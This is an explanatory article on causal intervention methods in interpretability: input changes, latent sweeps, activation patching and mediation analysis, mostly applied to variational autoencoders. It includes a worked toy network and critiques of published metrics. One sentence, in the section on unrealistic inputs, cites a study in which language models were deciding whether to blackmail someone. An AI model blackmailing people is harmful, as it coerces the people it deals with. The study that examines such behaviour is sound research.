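# Layered Causal Interventions for Locating Computation in Neural Networks: Input Changes, Latent Interventions, Activation Patching and Mediation Analysis

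## What is a causal intervention on a trained network?

A causal intervention on a trained neural network is an experiment in which a researcher sets a variable in the network to a chosen value, recomputes everything that depends on it, and compares the result with a run without the change. The variable may be part of the input or a number computed inside the network. These experiments help researchers find where a network computes something, such as which parts of a language model connect the word "nurse" with the pronoun "she". They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's behaviour by the functions of its internal parts.

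Researchers in this field commonly run four kinds of experiment: they change the input, set an internal variable directly, copy activity from one run into another, or measure what share of an effect passes through one part of the network. Each experiment tests something different, so a result from one cannot simply replace a result from another.

### A network as a chain of variables

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and passes on a new list. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and a single position in the list is a neuron. For an input x and three layers, the whole computation is:

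h1 = f1(x), h2 = f2(h1), y = f3(h2)

After training, the functions f1, f2 and f3 are fixed. A researcher can record h1 while the network runs, or replace it with another list of numbers and run the remaining layers to get a new h2 and a new y. The input x stays the same because it doesn't depend on h1. The causal inference notation for this replacement is do(h1 = v), where "do" means that the researcher set the value instead of letting the network compute it.

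A component is any part of a network that a researcher can overwrite in this way, such as a full layer or a single neuron. In language models it is often an attention head, which carries information from one word position to another. A component may also be a subspace, a combination of neurons treated as one variable.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is already its complete causal graph from input to output. Researchers therefore don't have to argue for a diagram of which variables influence which, as they would in most causal research, such as epidemiology. But a large language model has far too many neurons for anyone to read the graph directly, so researchers look for a much smaller graph containing only the components that account for a particular behaviour.

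They also need an output measure, a single number that summarises the behaviour under study. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) use the prompt "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The nurse prompt is the baseline input, or reference case, and the man prompt is the changed input, which differs from the baseline in the factor being studied. An effect is always defined relative to an output measure, so a different measure, such as the difference between the two probabilities, would give a different effect size for the same change in input.

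### An example network

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the difference between reading and overwriting easier to see. Its input has one factor, a, which is either 0 or 1. From a the network computes four latent variables, a latent variable being one coordinate of an internal representation. Three of them copy the factor, so that z1 = z2 = z4 = a, and the remaining one is constant, z3 = 0. The output is:

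y = 2·z1 + z2 + z1·z2 + 5·z3

| a | z1 | z2 | z3 | z4 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

When a changes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 4. Two units come from the term 2·z1, one from z2, and one from the product z1·z2, which contributes only when both variables are 1. The variable z4 carries complete information about a, but the output formula does not contain z4, so nothing downstream uses that information. The variable z3 has the largest coefficient and could move the output further than any other variable, but it has no effect here because it is 0 for both inputs.

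### Why overwriting supports stronger claims than correlation

Suppose a researcher could only record this network, without intervening on it. On every input, z1, z2 and z4 are equal and y is four times their shared value, so each of the three predicts the output perfectly. A regression could put all its weight on z4 and fit the data without error. More recordings would not help, because no input makes the three variables differ. The variable z3 would look irrelevant because it is constant.

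Overwriting separates them. In the run with a = 1, setting z4 to 0 leaves the output at 4, setting z1 to 0 lowers it to 1, and setting z3 to 1 raises it to 9.

The problem with z4 also arises in practice. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers who wanted to know what language models had learned relied heavily on probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property, often a grammatical one, from a network's activations. A probe on z4 would recover a with perfect accuracy. Vig and colleagues object that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the original model using it, and that it is hard to tell what the network has learned from what the probe has learned. Mueller and colleagues add that a probe may pick up a different property that happens to accompany the intended one, and that probing studies often did not check their claims causally.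 A successful probe still shows that information is available at a certain place, which is a reasonable first step in deciding where to intervene.

Setting z3 to 1 raised the output by 5, but this does not explain how the network responds to a, because no input ever makes z3 equal to 1. The intervention put the network into an off-distribution state, an internal state that natural inputs do not produce. Strictly speaking, so did the other two interventions, since z1 and z4 never differ from z2 in normal operation. We can distinguish variables that always change together only by changing one without the others, which requires some departure from natural states. Researchers disagree about how large that departure can be before it undermines a causal claim.

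A claim that a component matters is therefore incomplete without the specific component, the value that replaced its activation, the inputs, and the output measure. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers take replacement values from other inputs, use a constant such as zero, or add random noise, and that this choice significantly affects which components appear influential. In the example, replacing z1 with 0 in the run with a = 1 changes the output, but replacing it with 1 changes nothing because it is already 1.

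### From patients to language models

The ideas behind these experiments come from research on people. A mediator is a variable through which part of a cause's effect passes. *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding* (De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues, 2014) describes a long tradition of studying mediation in the social sciences and a more recent one in epidemiology. Social scientists used path analysis and systems of structural equations. Epidemiologists defined direct and indirect effects in terms of potential outcomes, which are the outcomes the same person would have under different treatments. This let them define the effects without committing to a particular statistical model.

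*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives an example that later authors have often reused. A drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find out how much of the drug's benefit to one patient is due to the aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. The only sure way to learn that amount is to give the patient the drug, but then the patient is no longer untreated.

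Randomising only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. This holds even in a crossover trial, where each participant receives both treatments in turn. They also showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common method at the time, can give biased results. Pearl later extended the definitions to nonlinear systems, in which the size of one path's effect can depend on the values along other paths, as with the product z1·z2 in the example network.

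Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020 by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in Pearl's example. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. This problem mostly disappears for a network, because a researcher can run the same sentence through it under any intervention, as often as necessary, and no earlier run affects a later one. A program can therefore compute quantities that epidemiologists can only estimate under assumptions.

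Researchers had manipulated neurons before 2020. Mueller and colleagues trace such experiments to 2017 and 2018. One of these studies trained a probe on a language model and then used the probe's gradients to alter the model's activations. Vig and colleagues contributed a systematic procedure that scores each component for its part in a specific behaviour. Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place later work in the same line of research, including causal tracing, a 2022 method that corrupts a language model's input with noise.

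### The variational autoencoder

Roy's four-level scheme grew out of work on a different type of network. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds a controlled amount of randomness to the code. It has two halves:

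- The encoder takes an input x and produces two numbers for each latent variable, a posterior mean μ and a posterior variance σ². Together they describe a bell curve of plausible values for that latent variable, given x.
- The decoder takes a code z and produces a reconstruction of the input. During training the code is a random draw, z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is standard normal noise.

Training maximises the following objective:

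L = E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The second is a penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In this case it compares the encoder's bell curve, q(z|x), with a fixed standard normal distribution, p(z), which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a single latent variable the penalty works out as:

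KL = ½·(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent variable with these values for every input carries no information about the input, because its distribution never changes. If an input instead gives μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty for that variable is about 3.8. Training therefore favours encoding information in a latent variable only when doing so improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty.

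The weight β sets how heavily that cost counts. Kingma and Welling's original objective corresponds to β = 1. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) made the weight adjustable. Values above 1 usually lead to a more disentangled code, in which separate latent variables follow separate factors of the data, such as an object's size and position. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the reconstructions often lose fidelity in exchange, because less information passes through the restricted code.

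VAEs are convenient for causal experiments because the decoder receives only the code, which is perhaps ten numbers, and a researcher can set each number by hand. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, a 2022 conference paper, used interventions on the code to quantify how latent variables relate to one another. It focused on the code and left open what each layer of the encoder contributes.

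### The four levels

In May 2025 Dip Roy and Rajiv Misra proposed a framework that applies four kinds of experiment to the same VAE. They did so because the usual disentanglement scores describe statistical relations between latent variables and factors, but do not show how a network separates the factors or fails to. The first version covered networks trained on images. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, March 2026) extended the framework to tabular data, such as credit records, and assigned a separate question to each kind of experiment. In tabular data, the "factor" that a researcher changes is a group of related columns, such as all those on a client's past payments.

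| Level | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input change | One group of input features, with all other features held fixed | How far the latent code moves | How does the encoder turn a change in the input into a change in the code? |
| 2. Latent intervention | One latent variable, swept over a range of values | The average change in the decoder's output | How strongly does each latent variable influence the output? |
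| 3. Activation patching | The activations of one encoder layer, replaced by those from another input | How far the latent code moves | How much does each encoder layer contribute to the code? |
| 4. Mediation analysis | One group of input features, while one encoder layer keeps its baseline activations | The fraction of the code's movement that disappears | What share of the input's effect passes through each encoder layer? |

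The encoder in Roy and colleagues' tabular networks has three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 neurons, followed by a code of ten latent variables. Level 2 intervenes on the code, and levels 3 and 4 intervene on the encoder's layers. The formulas use the posterior mean μ instead of a random draw from the bell curve to keep the noise ε out of the results.

The measurements at levels 1, 3 and 4 end at the latent code, and only those at level 2 extend to the decoder's output. In the example network, the step from a to the latent variables acts as the encoder and the formula for y as the decoder. A level 1 experiment would show that z4 responds to a as strongly as z1 does, while a level 2 experiment would show that z4 has no influence on the output. The same experiments would show that z3 doesn't respond to the input but has a large influence on the output. Both experiments are correct, but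 a researcher who ran only one of them would misjudge two of the four variables.

Language models usually have no separate code at which an experiment could stop, so patching and mediation experiments on them tend to measure the final output, as Vig and colleagues did with their ratio of pronouns. The example network has no encoder layers between a and the latent variables, so it suits the same convention of intervening on a latent variable and measuring y. Studies of "activation patching" may therefore measure either a change in the code or a change in the output, and these two quantities are not comparable without further work.

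Nothing in the definitions of the levels implies that level 4 offers better evidence than level 1, though the numbering may suggest it. A mediation ratio at level 4 describes how an effect travels through the encoder, but it doesn't show whether the decoder uses what arrives.

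## What responds when one factor of the input changes?

In a level 1 experiment, the researcher prepares two inputs that differ in one factor, runs the encoder on both, and measures how much each latent variable changes. The researcher doesn't overwrite anything inside the network or use the decoder.

### The response matrix

For a baseline input x and a changed input x̃, the shift in the code is:

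Δz = μ(x̃) − μ(x)

A single pair of inputs is not enough, because the shift can depend on the baseline. For example, a latent variable that computes the product of two factors responds to one of them only when the other is not zero. Researchers therefore average the absolute size of the shift over many baseline inputs. If they kept the sign, a latent variable that rises for half the inputs and falls by the same amount for the other half would appear not to respond. Repeating this for every factor gives the response matrix, which has a row for each latent variable and a column for each factor.

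Similar measurements predate the four-level framework. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) scored latent variables by whether they stay constant when factors other than their own change. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* built a related matrix by intervening on the latent code, with each intervention chosen to affect only one factor.

In the tabular study, each factor is a group of related columns. Roy and colleagues divide the 23 columns of a credit dataset into four groups: credit, payment status, bills and payments. They change a group by adding 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations to every column in it, leaving the other columns unchanged. The response matrix contains the average over these three sizes of change.

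They summarise the matrix with two scores. Both start from the share p of a latent variable's total movement that each group causes. With G groups, the focus of that latent variable is:

focus = 1 − H / ln G, where H = −Σ p·ln p

The focus is 1 if the latent variable responds to a single group and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Modularity is the plain average of this number over all latent variables. Feature-group disentanglement, or FGD, is an average weighted by how much each latent variable moves in total. The following matrix is invented:

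| Latent variable | Credit | Payment status | Bills | Payments | Total | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Modularity is 0.67 and FGD is 0.51. They differ because C hardly moves but counts as much as A in the plain average. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025), the earlier image study, defined modularity differently, as one minus the average correlation between the activation changes that different interventions cause, so modularity values are not comparable across the two studies.

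### Linearity at three points

Roy and colleagues used the three sizes of change to check whether the response grows steadily with the change. For each feature group, they fitted a straight line to the size of the response and computed R², the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for. R² was consistently above 0.96, and they concluded that the encoder is approximately linear within the tested range.

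This is a weak test because a straight line, with its adjustable slope and intercept, can come close to almost any three points that rise steadily. A response that grew with the square of the change would have values in the proportion 0.25 : 1 : 4, and it would still pass with an R² of 0.98. A response that grew with the logarithm of the change would also pass, with an R² of 0.964.

A researcher can test the square law better with the same data by adding zero as a fourth point, because an unchanged input causes no shift in the code. The R² of the square law then drops to 0.92. The ratio between the responses at 2 and 0.5 standard deviations is more informative still, because a proportional response grows fourfold over that range and a square law sixteenfold. Neither check covers decreases in the factor, because all three changes are increases.

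The encoder may well be close to linear here. It uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so it is exactly linear wherever no unit switches on or off. The response matrix averages over three sizes of change, which loses nothing if the response is proportional to the size, but can otherwise hide differences in the pattern of responses between sizes.

### Choosing the pair

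A level 1 experiment can reveal responses only to what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of pair determines which responses the researcher can see.

Pairs of images that differ in only one factor are easiest to find in synthetic datasets with labelled factors. The dSprites dataset contains 737,280 images of simple shapes, labelled by shape, scale, orientation and position. These factors vary independently, so each image has a counterpart that differs only in scale, for example. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labelled with yes/no facial attributes, ten of which served as factors in the image study. These attributes are correlated, and a real photograph rarely has a counterpart that differs in exactly one of them.

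The tabular study also used dSprites as its image reference, but with a different kind of pair. Roy and colleagues assigned each pixel to the factor that most affects it and treated each set of pixels as a feature group. Changing the "scale" group therefore raises the values of certain pixels but does not make the shape larger. The two studies' level 1 experiments on dSprites differ, even though they use the same factor names.

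For language models, the usual pair is two prompts that differ in one word. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) use a baseline prompt that lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and requests the glyph. The changed prompt requests the fruit instead. They required that the prompt contain everything needed for the answer, that the swap change the correct answer, and that the swapped words line up token by token. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) is stricter, and uses a text pair for token-level interventions only if the two texts have equal length and differ at exactly one token. Such alignment matters most when researchers then copy activations from one run to the other. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes each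 prompt's partner in advance, so that every method is tested on the same pairs.

Comparing the glyph and fruit prompts can show what responds to the requested field, but not what responds to the instruction to answer in one word, because both prompts contain that instruction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available examples, an analysis cannot recover either one separately. The choice of prompts can also change which components rank highest at later levels.

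### Does the edit change only one factor?

Even a one-word edit can change several things at once. Replacing "male" with "female" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording, and models are sensitive to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) swapped the gender terms in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question without changing the patient's gender, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

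In a second medical dataset, Yang and colleagues compared each edit with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender. Matching the amount of altered text mattered because, on one question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the prompt. The comparison could still detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

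These experiments measured answers, but the same control would work for a latent code. A researcher could add a column to the response matrix for a neutral edit of similar size, then count only changes in the code that are larger than those the neutral edit causes.

Another remedy is to make the side effects cancel. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score language models' responses. They used a language model to rewrite texts from negative to positive sentiment, but it also corrected typing errors, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixed two effects. They therefore rewrote the text again, back to its original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites, neither of which had typing errors. They prove that this works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive. A nonlinear encoder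 may not meet the second condition.

### Unrealistic inputs and correlated features

Adding standard deviations to columns can produce records that could not exist, most clearly with categorical data. Suppose a job category has three equally common values. The usual encoding gives each value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Adding one standard deviation to all three columns turns (1, 0, 0) into roughly (1.47, 0.47, 0.47), which doesn't correspond to any job. Similarly, raising all of a client's bills while leaving the payments unchanged may produce a combination that is very rare in the training data.

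Researchers have studied this problem for years in feature attribution, which scores input features by their influence on a model's output. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines shuffling one column of a dataset and measuring how much the predictions worsen. If the dataset includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling either one creates records of pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to them. In the paper's simulations, the outcome depended equally on five features, two of which were strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, while linear models ranked all five correctly. Extrapolation therefore matters most for flexible models, such as a VAE encoder, which is another reason to want a better test of linearity than three points.

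The problem persists in current work. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measured this kind of bias in image, text and tabular models, and found that a small linear correction to the model's outputs often reduced it as well as retraining did. The correction is useful for explaining classifications, but less useful in a level 1 experiment, because correcting the latent code in this way would mean studying the encoder with an extra layer attached.

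Another option is to generate realistic replacements with a second model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this the principled solution but notes that researchers must then validate the second model. Unrealistic inputs do not always exaggerate an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into the written reasoning of language models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or by other models had almost no effect on the decision, and the models often ignored them or quickly backtracked.

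*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a good argument for changing correlated features separately. It distinguishes a feature of the world from the number that a program receives as input. Two features may always occur together in the world, but we can still change one input to the program without changing the other. The paper's example is a function that returns x1 and ignores x2, with data in which the two are always equal. An attribution method that preserves the correlation gives x2 half the credit for the output's deviation from its average. A method that changes the inputs independently gives x2 no credit, which is correct because the function ignores it.

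*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that whether to change features independently or preserve their correlations depends on the question. Independent changes identified more useful features for loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk a model assigned them. Methods that preserved the correlations were better at finding which genes drive a simulated drug response.

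Level 1 concerns the encoder, so separating correlated features is legitimate. An experiment that raises only the bills measures how the encoder responds to that artificial record. Clients who have higher bills would usually have different payments too, so the result should not be described as the encoder's response to such clients.

### The random-grouping control

Roy and colleagues used domain knowledge to group the tabular features, but another researcher might have divided the columns differently. As a control, they shuffled the features among the groups ten times for each of their 75 trained models, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculated both scores.

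| Score | Meaningful groups | Random groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Feature-group disentanglement | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.041 |

The gap had the same sign for every dataset and architecture, which the paper takes as confirmation that the groups capture real structure. The consistency supports that reading, but random groups already produce 81% of the modularity score and 70% of the FGD score. Group size probably explains part of this, since changing more columns tends to move the code further.

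The gaps are also small when expressed as shares of a latent variable's movement. In a dataset with four groups, if one group causes the largest share and the other three split the rest evenly, a modularity of 0.080 corresponds to a largest share of about 47%, and 0.099 to about 49%. For FGD, the largest share rises from about 49% to 54%.

The evidence is weaker than the count of 75 models suggests, because they share only five groupings, one per dataset. Ten shuffles are also too few to test any single model. Even if the meaningful grouping beat all ten, it would rank first of eleven, which happens by chance about 9% of the time. The control therefore supports only the claim that, on average, the chosen groups match the latent variables slightly better than arbitrary groups do. It is not evidence that they are the best groups, and the modularity of 0.099 is hard to interpret without the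 0.080 for comparison. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) left a modularity score out of its main ranking of models for a similar reason, the score's high chance level.

### A response does not show use

In the example network, the only factor is a, so the response matrix has a single column. Changing a from 0 to 1 gives:

| Latent variable | Response to a | Term in the output formula |
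|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 2·z1 and z1·z2 |
| z2 | 1 | z2 and z1·z2 |
| z3 | 0 | 5·z3 |
| z4 | 1 | none |

The three responses of 1 are causal effects, since changing a caused z1, z2 and z4 to change. A probing classifier cannot establish causation. But z4 has the same response as z1, although the output formula does not contain z4. To tell z1 and z4 apart, the researcher has to set each latent variable directly and observe the output.

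## What happens to the output when a latent variable is set?

In a level 2 experiment, the encoder supplies only the starting code, so any change in the output is an effect of the latent variable the researcher sets.

### Causal effect strength

Roy and colleagues score each latent variable by its causal effect strength, or CES. For latent variable d, the procedure is:

1. Encode an input, take the posterior means μ as its code, and decode them to get a reference output.
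2. Replace the number at position d with a value v, keep all the others, and decode again.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two outputs over all n output numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 51 evenly spaced values of v, repeat everything for many inputs, and average the results.

With D for the decoder and μ[d → v] for the altered code, the formula is:

CES(d) = average over inputs and values v of (1/n)·Σ |D(μ[d → v]) − D(μ)|

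This is the 2026 version of the score. In their 2025 image study, Roy and colleagues summed the squared difference over all the pixels. Doubling every change in the output doubles the 2026 score but quadruples the 2025 one. A standard VAE trained on dSprites scores 8.2 in the image study and 0.168 in the tabular study. The networks also differ, but most of that gap comes from the formula.

The gradient of the output with respect to each latent variable takes less compute than a sweep, but it describes only the effect of an infinitesimally small change. If the decoder ignores a variable until it passes 2, the gradient at 0 is zero, even though a sweep up to 3 would reveal the effect.

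In the example network, we can set each latent variable to 1 if it is 0, or to 0 if it is 1. The table shows how much y changes in each case.

| Latent variable | Change in y when a = 0 | Change in y when a = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| z2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| z3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| z4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment separates z4 from z1, as intended, but it gives the highest score to z3, which no input changes. CES measures how strongly the decoder would respond to a change in a variable, whether or not the encoder ever changes it.

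The table also shows that changing latent variables one at a time can miss part of their joint effect. When a = 0, raising z1 and z2 separately moves the output by 2 and 1, a total of 3, but raising both together moves it by 4. The extra 1 comes from the product z1·z2. Averaging over inputs mixes the effects from two different starting points and does not recover this extra 1.

A trained VAE is unlikely to contain a variable like z3. Training adds noise to z3, and the output would contain that noise multiplied by 5. This would make the reconstruction worse unless the encoder kept the noise small, which the loss penalizes. Training can avoid both the reconstruction error and the penalty by shrinking the coefficient to zero. Networks trained without such noise, including most language models, have no comparable mechanism for removing uninformative variables like z3.

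### Where the output changes

CES combines the size of a change with its extent. As Roy and colleagues point out, moving a large object and slightly tinting the whole image can produce similar scores. They therefore add a second measure, intervention specificity, which is high when the change is concentrated in a small part of the output. They square the change at each pixel and divide by the total, which gives each pixel a share p of the change. The specificity is:

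S = 1 / (H + ε), where H = −Σ p·ln p

H is the entropy of the shares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A change spread evenly over all 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image gives an H of 8.3 and an S of 0.12, while one spread evenly over 100 pixels gives an S of 0.22. The continuous VAEs in the image study scored about 0.19 on dSprites, which corresponds to an even spread over roughly 190 pixels.

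A concentrated change can involve several factors at once. A dSprites image shows one small shape on an empty background, so changing the shape's size, orientation or position alters pixels in much the same region. A latent variable that mixes all three could still have high specificity.

### How far to sweep

In the image study, v ran from −3 to 3 for every latent variable. That range covers 99.7% of the standard normal distribution in the KL penalty.

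Roy and colleagues later argued that a fixed range is unfair to variables with a narrow distribution, because the sweep pushes them to values that the decoder has never received. They replaced it with a posterior-calibrated range, v = μ + s·t, where t runs from −3 to 3 and s is an effective standard deviation. To find s, they compute two spreads and use the larger:

- the standard deviation of the posterior means across the dataset, which shows how far the variable moves from one input to another;
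- the typical posterior standard deviation for a single input, calculated as the square root of the geometric mean of σ².

They derive the effect of this change for a decoder that is approximately linear in the variable. A shift of δ then changes the output by |J|·|δ|, where J is the slope. Over a fixed range from −3 to 3, the average size of the shift is 1.5. Over the calibrated range, it is 1.5·s. The slope cancels from the ratio:

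calibrated CES / fixed CES ≈ s

If s is 0.1, the fixed range overestimates the variable's influence tenfold. According to Roy and colleagues, values near 0.1 are common in a β-VAE with a strong KL penalty.

The derivation is sound apart from a small approximation. The fixed sweep sets the variable to values between −3 and 3 whatever its starting value, so the average shift is 1.5 only when μ = 0. For other means between −3 and 3, the average shift is 1.5 + μ²/6, which is about 11% larger when μ² averages 1. Whether the fixed range causes large errors in practice depends on how often s is small.

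### Does the fixed range overestimate tenfold?

The example that motivates the correction contains an arithmetic error. Roy and colleagues write that a variable with a posterior variance of 0.01 would be tested 300 standard deviations from its mean. The standard deviation is 0.1, the square root of the variance, so a value of 3 lies 30 standard deviations from a mean of 0.

Even 30 is misleading, because it is in units of the uncertainty about a single input. A small posterior variance usually means that the encoder uses the variable to distinguish between inputs, which requires the means to be spread out. The decoder may therefore regularly receive values near 2 or −2.

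We can work out how small s can be from the training objective. Take a trained VAE and multiply the mean and standard deviation of one latent variable by c for every input. Then divide the weights that connect this variable to the decoder's first layer by c. The two changes cancel, so every reconstruction stays the same, but the average penalty becomes:

average KL = ½·(c²·E[μ² + σ²] − 1 − ln c² − E[ln σ²])

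This is smallest when c² = 1/E[μ² + σ²]. At an optimum, no rescaling can lower the penalty any further, so the best value of c must already be 1. It follows that:

E[μ² + σ²] = 1

The weight β multiplies the whole penalty, so it does not affect the result. A similar argument, which shifts the variable and compensates in the decoder's bias, shows that the means average to 0. The variance of the means and the average posterior variance therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 0.71.

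The following cases satisfy this rule. The last column shows how much a fixed range overestimates the calibrated CES.

| Latent variable | Standard deviation of the means | Average σ² | s | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for every input | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Half signal, half noise | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Used for one input in five | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Unused | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

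The top row uses the posterior variance of 0.01 from Roy and colleagues' example, where the correction is negligible. In the third row, σ² is 1 for 80% of inputs and 0.0001 for the rest. The value there is below 0.71 because the formula for s uses a geometric mean, which a few very small variances can pull far below the ordinary average. For s to be 0.1, the average posterior variance would have to be at least 0.99 and its geometric mean at most 0.01, which is hardly plausible for a trained network.

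The argument holds only if the penalty compares each variable with a standard normal distribution, the decoder starts with a linear layer that can absorb the rescaling, and no other term in the objective depends on the variable's scale. A penalty on the size of the weights can break the last condition, and the image study used a small one. Three of the five architectures in the tabular study add further terms to the objective, so the rule would need a separate check for them.

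Training must also have reached a point where the gradient is zero. Lücke, Forster and Dai (2020), in *The ELBO of Variational Autoencoders Converges to a Sum of Three Entropies*, use the same kind of rescaling in a proof that holds at every such point, including local optima, and for finite datasets. They add that real training only gets close to these points, because it stops after a finite time and its updates are noisy.

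Asperti and Trentin (2020), in *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*, call the rule the variance law and use it to check training. They measured a sum of about 0.96 at the end of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On CelebA, the sum ranged from 0.62 to 1.02 across different networks and training lengths. They also found that the average posterior variance of a latent variable typically moves close to 0 if the network uses the variable and close to 1 if it doesn't, as in the top and bottom rows of the table. Even if a variable had a sum of 0.62, divided equally between the two spreads, s would be 0.56 and the overestimate would be 1.8.

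The correction is therefore usually small for the standard and β objectives. It also makes little difference for variables that a strong penalty has switched off. Their posterior variance is close to 1, so the two ranges are nearly the same, and the decoder's output does not depend on these variables over either range. Researchers who suspect a larger error in a particular model can check by reporting s for each latent variable.

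Calibration can even extend the sweep beyond the fixed range. Read literally, the formula centres the range on each input's mean, so for an input with a mean of 2 and s = 1, the calibrated sweep runs up to 5, whereas the fixed one stops at 3.

### Realistic values in unrealistic combinations

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* draws the replacement from the values the latent variable takes across the dataset, so there is no range to choose. Common values then come up often and extreme ones rarely, whereas an evenly spaced sweep gives both equal weight.

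Keeping each latent variable within its usual range doesn't guarantee a realistic code. Suppose a VAE uses two latent variables to represent an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1. At the point (0, 1), replacing the first coordinate with 1 gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Both values are ordinary for their variables, but no angle produces them together. Adjusting the range of a single variable can't prevent this.

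The same paper decodes the altered code and encodes the output again. If the decoder turns (1, 1) into an image of some ordinary angle, the encoder may place that image back on the circle at about (0.7, 0.7). The second coordinate then also changes, although the researcher altered only the first. This suggests that the two latent variables represent one quantity and that researchers should set them together. A low CES for either one alone would reveal little about how the network uses the angle.

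### Discrete codes

Sweeping a latent variable works poorly on a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE). Before decoding, the network replaces the encoder's output vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned during training. The decoder therefore never receives a vector between codebook entries.

Suppose two neighbouring entries are (0, 0) and (4, 0). If a researcher raises the first coordinate from 0 to 1.9, the network maps it back to 0 and the output stays the same. At 2.1 the nearest entry becomes (4, 0), and the output may change completely. If the neighbouring entry were (10, 0), a sweep up to 3 would stop before the output changes, and the CES would be zero even though the variable affects the output.

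Roy and colleagues tested a VQ-VAE with 512 codebook entries. On dSprites its average CES was 0.166, compared with between 5.0 and 8.2 for the five continuous architectures. Of the ten variables they swept, one scored 1.12 and the others between 0.00 and 0.19. Yet the VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six architectures, so its code must have carried information that the decoder used.

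The paper describes this network's CES as nearly zero on every dataset, but on 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated colour images, it reached 9.4, about 41% of the standard VAE's score. This is consistent with snapping, because the result depends on how often a sweep from −3 to 3 crosses a boundary between entries. That range also has no special meaning here, since a VQ-VAE does not compare its code with a standard normal distribution.

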